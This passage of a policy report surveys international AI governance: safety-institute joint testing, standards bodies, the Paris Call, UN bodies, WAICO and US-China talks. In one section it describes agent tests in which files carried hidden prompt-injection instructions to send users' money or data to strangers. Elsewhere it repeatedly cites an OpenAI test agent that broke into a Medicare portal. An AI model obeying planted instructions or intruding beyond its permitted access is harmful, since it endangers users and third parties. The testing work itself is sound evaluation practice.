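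The pilot shows that institutes can trace a disagreement if they see each other's logs. They may be less willing to share logs when a test concerns weapons or hacking. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would still withhold sensitive test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, which a foreign regulator would most want to check.

### Tests in other languages, and tests of agents

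The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, examined whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages, from English to Telugu. Singapore ran about 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language checked the grades.

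The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers working in the same language could also reach different judgements, despite detailed instructions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025)). A licensing authority that relied on automatic grading could therefore approve a model whose safeguards fail in its own country's language.

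In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large's hacking skills. It ran 40 tasks ten times each in English and Korean, and ran a French set of 13,000 prompts ten times. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand, so they did not have to reconcile their results afterwards.

Having one institute run nearly all the tests on one platform made the results more consistent, but it left the others with few independent results for comparison, and an error in the platform would affect everyone. Australia and Japan reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese respectively to see whether a different computing set-up mattered, but Kenya did not rerun its tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) calls the arrangement "extractive collaboration", because Kenya worked on results from Singapore's platform without choosing the models or defining the measures. In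 Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so Kenya had a practical reason to check them.

Kenya had more say in the third exercise, which tested AI agents in July 2025, and wrote ten fraud tasks for it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants, without the United States. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. Britain led a part on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

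In the fraud and leaks part, agents used simulated tools, such as a file reader, so a failure could not hurt anyone. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless request. Other tasks were ambiguous. For example, if two contacts had the same name, a safe agent would ask which one should get the document.

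Two AI judges and human reviewers then marked each attempt. Seah and colleagues calculated how often a judge and a human disagreed:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which judge and human disagree ÷ tasks that the human could assess

A low rate would let institutes test many more tasks than people could mark. But Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a task's intent can be open to interpretation, so two human reviewers could also disagree. They describe the models only as a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same models.

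Seah and colleagues treat the models' results as secondary to learning how to test agents. The network also warned in 2025 against reading its results as showing whether a model was fit for release. The exercises were a sensible way to find faults in the methods, but none had two institutes separately judge whether a frontier model was safe enough. Mutual recognition would depend on how often institutes agreed on that judgement.

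### How a technical standard is made

A guide from the institutes has little legal force, whereas a formal standard can become binding if a law refers to it. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies or committees, each with one vote. In August 2024 SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers, and had published 31 standards, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

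The ISO process begins when a member proposes a standard and enough others agree to supply experts. A working group writes a draft, and national bodies comment on it. They then have twelve weeks to vote on a revised text, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so a standard proposed when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 would probably appear in mid-2027. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years.

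Industry supplies many of the experts, which helps make standards practical but also lets companies influence the rules they will have to follow. Most of the finished texts are behind a paywall. SC 42 has concentrated on general topics such as terminology and risk management, and has done much less on tests for frontier models.

The European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work in a similar way, but the European Commission can ask them for a particular standard. If the Commission accepts the result, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, which contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the duties for those systems.

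*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* proposes involving the institutes because they combine technical expertise with government backing. It compares three groups of countries that could write frontier standards.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and tests |
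| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans and other measures that build trust |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and ways for systems to work together |

The ratings are the paper's own judgements. The first group closely resembles the existing network, which includes Kenya but not Germany or Italy. The paper suggests this group could write a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42. That would give other countries a say, though only after the Seoul signatories had made the main choices.

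The high rating for speed depends on the members having similar goals. They split over the Paris statement in 2025, less than a year after the Seoul Declaration, and the United States now opposes binding rules that others in the group already have. The members could probably still agree on how to measure hacking ability, but agreeing on a common safety threshold, the paper's example for this group, would be much harder.

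### The standards that AI executives want

In 2026 the heads of three leading developers called for common international standards. According to Regroup Playbook, Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed a "global standards body" over the summer, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the United States to lead on shared standards for frontier AI. Hassabis's approach might be quicker, since the US government could begin with the companies on its territory, but other countries would have more reason to trust standards from a body in which they had a vote.

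Sam Altman of OpenAI told G7 leaders in Évian, France, on 17 June that countries needed an "international forum". The forum would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026)). He left out the powers to inspect developers and restrict deployment that he had proposed in 2023.

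Developers have a commercial interest in common standards. Regroup Playbook cites a report in which the International Chamber of Commerce says that differing national standards are already raising companies' costs. Audit firms also want common standards because they have no globally recognised benchmark to audit against. These interests make a shared test more likely, but they are also a reason for governments to decide for themselves what counts as passing.

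### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Macron followed up the Évian talks with a meeting of about 50 people on 9 November, many of them attending by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration signed by governments and companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration as building on earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments.

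The first of the declaration's three commitments is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and loss of control. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a public repository, using a standard format. They also recognise that the institutes' network can help make results comparable. Even without agreement on thresholds, the repository would let outsiders see when two institutes got different results, but only if the institutes published their prompts and settings along with the scores.

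Under the second commitment of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which concerns responsibility, signatories are to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" would allow one country to accept another's standards, but the declaration does not oblige any country to do so. The commitment also adds little to what American developers must do at home, where federal standards are voluntary.

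Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They must also be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover internal tests like the one behind the Medicare breach. Developers only acknowledge the danger of users removing the safeguards from models that have already been downloaded. Policy makers recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale damage crosses borders.

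Under the third commitment, governments, researchers and companies will share information and build early-warning systems. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and reporting serious ones promptly, but set no deadline. They will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Policy makers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

### Who signed

Official lists of the first signatories differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The Dutch government's list omits Sakana AI and adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those three countries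 attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the Dutch may have listed participants as signatories. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and Macron later put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders (dpa-AFX).

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta were absent from the first list, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, joined the meeting. xAI was not on either list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have therefore made promises to foreign governments that their own government has not endorsed. If one of them breaks a promise, the other signatories can complain or use whatever national laws they have.

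Even among the participants, rules will not fully converge. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Britain wants to continue the discussion at the G20, which it chairs in 2027.

### Macron's market-access condition

The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration is too weak to be effective, and the text supports that criticism. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits, which governments had promised to agree on at the Paris summit 21 months earlier. Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's announcement, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced.

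Macron has since proposed a way to enforce the declaration. In a video message to the UN's Bridgetown summit in Barbados, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles. The EU could apply such a condition far more effectively than France alone, because it sets the rules for its single market.

Macron's condition would probably persuade Google and Meta to sign, because they earn a great deal in Europe and signing would commit them to little. A company could sign, decide that an outside evaluation was not "appropriate", and keep its market access. The condition would do more if it required a result, such as an independent test report that met a common standard. Governments would then need institutes that agree on how to run the test, and the 2024 pilot suggests that this includes the wording of the prompts.

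Pressure on the American and Chinese governments would be much weaker. The nine states on the Dutch list produce roughly a seventh of the world's economic output, or a little over a quarter with the rest of the EU. In the earlier model of a trade ban, joining became worthwhile only when members controlled more than half of the market. The United States could also respond to a safety condition with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over digital rules.

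## Bodies open to every state: the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Fewer than a dozen states appear on the first lists of signatories to the Paris declaration. The United Nations has 193 members, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which any state may join. Both give a say to countries that use frontier AI but do not build it, though neither can order a developer to do anything. The Council of Europe has written an AI treaty that would bind the states that ratify it.

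### The UN panel and the yearly dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, scientists and campaigners discuss policy.

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the secretary-general proposes members after an open call and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

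The panel writes one report a year and can add short briefs on particular themes. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could report that a type of safeguard often fails but could not tell governments to ban models that rely on it. The panel reviews existing research instead of testing models, and it has no right to demand information from a company. Military AI is outside the remit of both the panel and the dialogue.

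The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lasts up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls its format "non-negotiating". Governments exchange views, and two co-chairs write a summary.

Neither body received new money from the UN's regular budget. UN staff support them out of existing resources, and the Assembly encourages states, foundations and companies to donate. The panel could therefore rely partly on donations from the industry it assesses. Donors must make their contributions public, which would at least let outsiders see the conflict of interest.

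Even these modest terms took seven months to agree. Consultations began in January 2025, and diplomats had held four readings of the draft by early May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The Assembly then adopted the resolution without a vote, but when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments.

### The International AI Safety Report

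The panel followed an earlier attempt at a scientific consensus. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributors, including experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A second edition followed in February 2026. Like the UN panel's reports, it reviews existing research and recommends no particular policy.

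Its scope is narrower: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates, and how developers and governments can manage them. The UN panel also covers the opportunities AI offers and its effects on society. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's preliminary report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

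A licensing authority would probably find the Safety Report more useful, because it focuses on the models the authority would have to judge. But far more governments had a say in choosing the UN panel's members, so a government that distrusts Western institutions may take the panel's findings more seriously.

A yearly report is also slow for this subject. The Safety Report began including shorter updates between editions in late 2025, and the UN panel can use its thematic briefs in the same way.

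### Geneva in July 2026, New York in May 2027

The dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, where the panel released its preliminary report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced a child safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build AI skills, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. None of these measures would involve testing or restricting frontier models. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

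The co-chairs of the second session, planned for New York in May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments and agreeing "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the panel and the dialogue. The review takes place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when member states may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

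Camelli and de Mooij want governments to use the two sessions to prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a framework with six annexes, two of which relate directly to licensing. One would set a common method for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. The other would define the minimum documents that developers supply and offer templates for mutual recognition. A regulator in Kenya could then accept a test report from Singapore without first negotiating what the report should contain.

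Governments would have to negotiate these annexes, which is the obstacle, because they did not create the dialogue for that purpose. "Common understandings" commit them to much less. For example, two countries can agree that testing is a priority and still refuse to accept each other's tests.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call, and the Bridgetown summit

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Norway and Finland, which signed the Paris declaration, have issued a separate call for the control of frontier AI models. By 20 November, the European Commission and 32 states, about a sixth of the UN's membership, had signed the call.

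On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. It would also include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

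Three days earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework in the last item as a smaller step than it sounds. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. On that description, oversight would fall to national bodies, which can examine a foreign company's model only if the company agrees or wants to sell in their country. The organisers also did not plan a negotiated text for the summit.

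The framework could do more good in preparing countries for incidents. Gill cited World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. There are roughly 25 low-income countries, so most cannot have a team. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to the wrong inbox in Australia, but an agency there had staff who could act on it. Guterres also wants countries to use common terminology and share lessons from serious incidents (WAM (2026)), which is the mildest degree of harmonisation and would require very little of governments.

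Poorer countries can also help test models in local languages. The day before the summit, the UN panel published a brief recommending such tests because many models perform worse and can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Guterres said that a UN-supported network for building AI skills now has 27 centres, which could run some of these tests if they had the money.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and she wants the switch to be a condition of sale.

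Barbados could fairly easily arrange a kill switch for models it buys, since a contract can include the right to disconnect them. But the switch would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a server abroad, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, because Barbados would not have bought that agent. It would then have to seek damages from a foreign company that might have no assets on the island. Using the switch would also disrupt hospitals or tax offices if they depended on the model.

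Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start the talks.

### What WAICO's founding agreement allows

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the week after the UN dialogue in Geneva. Eight more countries had joined by the time SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which lists them by region.

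| Region | Founders (16 July 2026) | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
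| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 country or EU member has signed, and neither has India. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate is high for population, since the countries have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 40%.

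WAICO has two organs: a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 29 members, a meeting needs at least 20, and if exactly 20 attend and vote, 14 can adopt a decision. With 37 members, the figures are 25 and 17. No country, including China, has a veto.

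The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. If the organisation had only three members, two would be enough to hold a meeting and, if they agreed, to decide for the whole organisation. Magliveras thinks the organisation's future will be in doubt if few of the other signatories ratify the agreement.

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. The agreement tasks it with matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training people, encouraging joint research and open-source software, and supporting the UN's work. It is also meant to "align and coordinate" its members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Its listed functions do not include inspecting developers, testing models or punishing states, so it could not act as a licensing authority or check national regulators.

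Its power to make rules is less clear. Magliveras thinks it could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. But coordinating members' rules is a weaker power than issuing rules for them, and the Council would need support from states as different as Brazil and Iran. A member that objected could leave with a year's notice.

Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. China could have more influence than its one vote gives it, because Chinese companies are the obvious donors and the headquarters is in Shanghai.

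In *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published on Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing, the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang argued for a stronger organisation of the same name that would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Its members would first sign a general convention and later add protocols with stricter duties, so they would not have to settle everything at once. It would also have a facility for evaluating frontier models and a fund to transfer technology to poorer countries. The WAICO that China founded also aims to spread the technology, but it does not monitor compliance.

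### What members get out of it

Many governments care more about the practical help WAICO offers than about a vote on safety standards. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová notes that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. She thinks WAICO mostly repackages what China already does with individual countries. She also points out that China may look like the more predictable supplier after the United States briefly required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's models.

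Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, sees WAICO as a way to normalise Chinese practices abroad, including state control of information. He argues that an organisation that trains officials and writes standards gradually shapes what those officials regard as good practice. China's rules for chatbots give his concern some support, because the required tests mainly cover content.

However, WAICO could improve safety if it persuaded Chinese developers to test their models more thoroughly before release. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. Developers publish the weights of many Chinese models, so users in poorer countries are adopting them quickly. Western regulators have little power to reduce the resulting risks.

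Kenya could help with that because it is the only country in both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes. It has written fraud tests for the network and could propose similar ones to WAICO's Council. It would need allies, since it has one of 37 votes and few experts.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had announced in 2023. He has reason to welcome it, because the agreement commits WAICO to supporting the UN process. But if WAICO's members settle their positions in Shanghai before each UN dialogue, and Western countries do the same at the G7, the dialogue could become an exchange of prepared statements between two blocs.

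### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe (2024)). Countries outside Europe can join too, and the United States signed on the first day. Georgia also signed that day and has since signed the WAICO agreement.

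States that join the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their design and use. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain about serious harm to their rights and, where the context calls for it, tell people when they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

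The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this research exemption covers the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent but was testing it on the open internet.

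Each party to the convention reports its actions to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. Nobody inspects the parties. The convention sets no compute threshold and requires no licence, so a country could comply fully and still let companies train any model they liked.

The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. Magliveras wrote in August 2026, almost two years after it opened for signature, that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The European Commission had proposed in June 2025 that the EU join (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). EU approval would count towards the five ratifications but not towards the three required from Council of Europe members.

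### Why poorer countries want a vote

One argument for universal bodies is that the others leave out many countries. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance. They cite UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no major computing centre for AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before joined a discussion on AI.

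These countries will still suffer some of the harm, so fairness is one reason to include them. Another is that rules on frontier AI need their cooperation. American controls on chips depend partly on what data centre operators in Malaysia disclose, and a developer that wanted to avoid licensing would look for a country that had not agreed to any rules. Officials are also more likely to enforce a standard they helped to write than one they received from Washington or Brussels.

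A UN seat gives small and poorer states limited power, because they vote mainly on measures that are advisory. Barbados has the same vote as the United States in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. Only the Security Council can impose binding measures, and the United States and China can veto those.

### Too slow and too divided?

The panel's preliminary report came almost 18 months after the first consultation, even though the panel has no powers. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model, withdrew it on government orders and trained a new safeguard for it in about three weeks. A dialogue that meets for two days a year cannot supervise decisions made this quickly. It could at most agree on rules for a permanent staff to apply.

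The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a study of 714 policy documents from four international organisations, favours cooperation in specific areas over comprehensive agreement on broad principles. The 1944 aviation agreement supports this view because it left out routes and fares. For AI, incident reports and tests in local languages would be reasonable places to start. Both are useful to the United States and China as well as to Barbados, and neither requires a government to give up control of its companies.

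In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) admit that the UN is slow but want to build on it. Both were involved in the advisory body that proposed the panel and the dialogue. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments to regulate and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but would not license every model.

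Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition rather than wait years for unanimity. They suggest countries such as Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. The United States and China would eventually be indispensable, but they could not delay the start. Chesterman and Hall argue that the main divide is between governments and private companies, not between East and West.

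Every government has trouble overseeing the leading AI developers, but the American and Chinese governments have legal power over them and the others mostly do not. A coalition without those two governments could still get some access to the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration although the American government did not. Such access lasts only while the company agrees and its government allows it, as British users learned from the American order of June 2026.

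Starting with a coalition could also repeat the exclusion that universal bodies are meant to end. If a dozen fairly rich countries wrote the tests, Kenya or Barbados would later join an agency whose methods were already set. The coalition could reduce this problem by giving some poorer countries seats and paid experts from the beginning. An agency that does not issue licences would have little reason to refuse them.

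## The dialogue between the United States and China

Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition start work without the United States and China. But these two governments decide how far any wider scheme can go, because most frontier developers are on their territory and subject to their laws. If only one of them required licences, the other's developers could carry on as before. Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that other nations are in the AI race but "mostly it is the two of us". The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established think tank, similarly argues that only these two countries can lead the rest towards an effective framework, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. So far the two governments have agreed only on a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a channel for warning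 each other about incidents.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the two sides came for different reasons. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated the meeting as a discussion of AI's risks. China put its foreign ministry's department for North America in charge and gave the technical ministries a supporting role. It seems to have valued the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship.

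The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on chips. The chip dispute was probably the bigger obstacle. China had little reason to discuss the safety of advanced models with a government that was trying to stop it from building them. The two sides agreed to a second round, but it never took place.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with this result, so the talks were not a complete failure. The statement was easy for both governments to make, since neither had proposed letting a machine launch missiles, and it included no way to check compliance. It also left open how much AI could do before a human decides, such as judging whether a radar signal is an incoming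 missile. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on specific red lines and extend the agreement to Britain, France and Russia.

### Three summits in 2026

Formal talks on AI risks resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first session was held in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

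Attaching the AI talks to trade negotiations gives them regular meetings and senior officials, but it also means a trade dispute could stop them. The current trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments extended it by only two months, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). China has broken off useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

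Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. Both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The day before, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

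Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange would be a first step towards common tests. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

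Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the incident channel nor the session of the AI dialogue due that month.

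Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

Bessent gave one detail, that the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, but he described the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second. No written statement from the meeting settles which version is correct, because none included the agreement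 (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Requiring human approval may also achieve little if the person has only seconds to consider a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

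The two leaders are expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish the terms of the incident channel there, which would be more useful than another general promise about human control.

### What the channel leaves open

Bessent says either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes reports that public statements do not specify what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after a warning.

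In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. An American company's agent might, for example, break into a Chinese electricity firm's network during a test, much as OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could suspect American intelligence. A quick message from Washington might prevent that misreading.

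The US government would first have to know about the break-in. No federal law requires the company to report it, and the company may not notice for weeks, as in the Medicare case. The channel therefore depends on each country's reporting rules, because being able to reach Beijing quickly makes little difference if a company takes two months to tell its government.

The two governments would also need a threshold for reporting incidents. Important warnings could get lost if they report every unauthorised access by an agent, but a warning may come too late to prevent serious damage if they wait for proof of it. A sensible rule would require an early message when an agent may have entered critical infrastructure, even if nobody yet knows how. Open-weight models make it harder to decide who should send the message. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital,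 China's government may know nothing about it.

To act on the messages it receives, each side would need people on duty at all hours who understand both languages and can reach the engineers running the affected systems. The governments should also agree on whether the sender must stop the agent and hand over its logs, and whether a warning counts as an admission of fault. If it does, lawyers will want to check every message before it is sent.

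### The hotline and the nuclear accident convention

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. The line carried typed messages, not calls, and each government promised to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The agreement said the line was for emergencies but did not require either government to send a warning.

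American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. He explained the action before the Soviets could misread it, and the most useful thing a channel between the United States and China on AI could do is allow the same kind of explanation.

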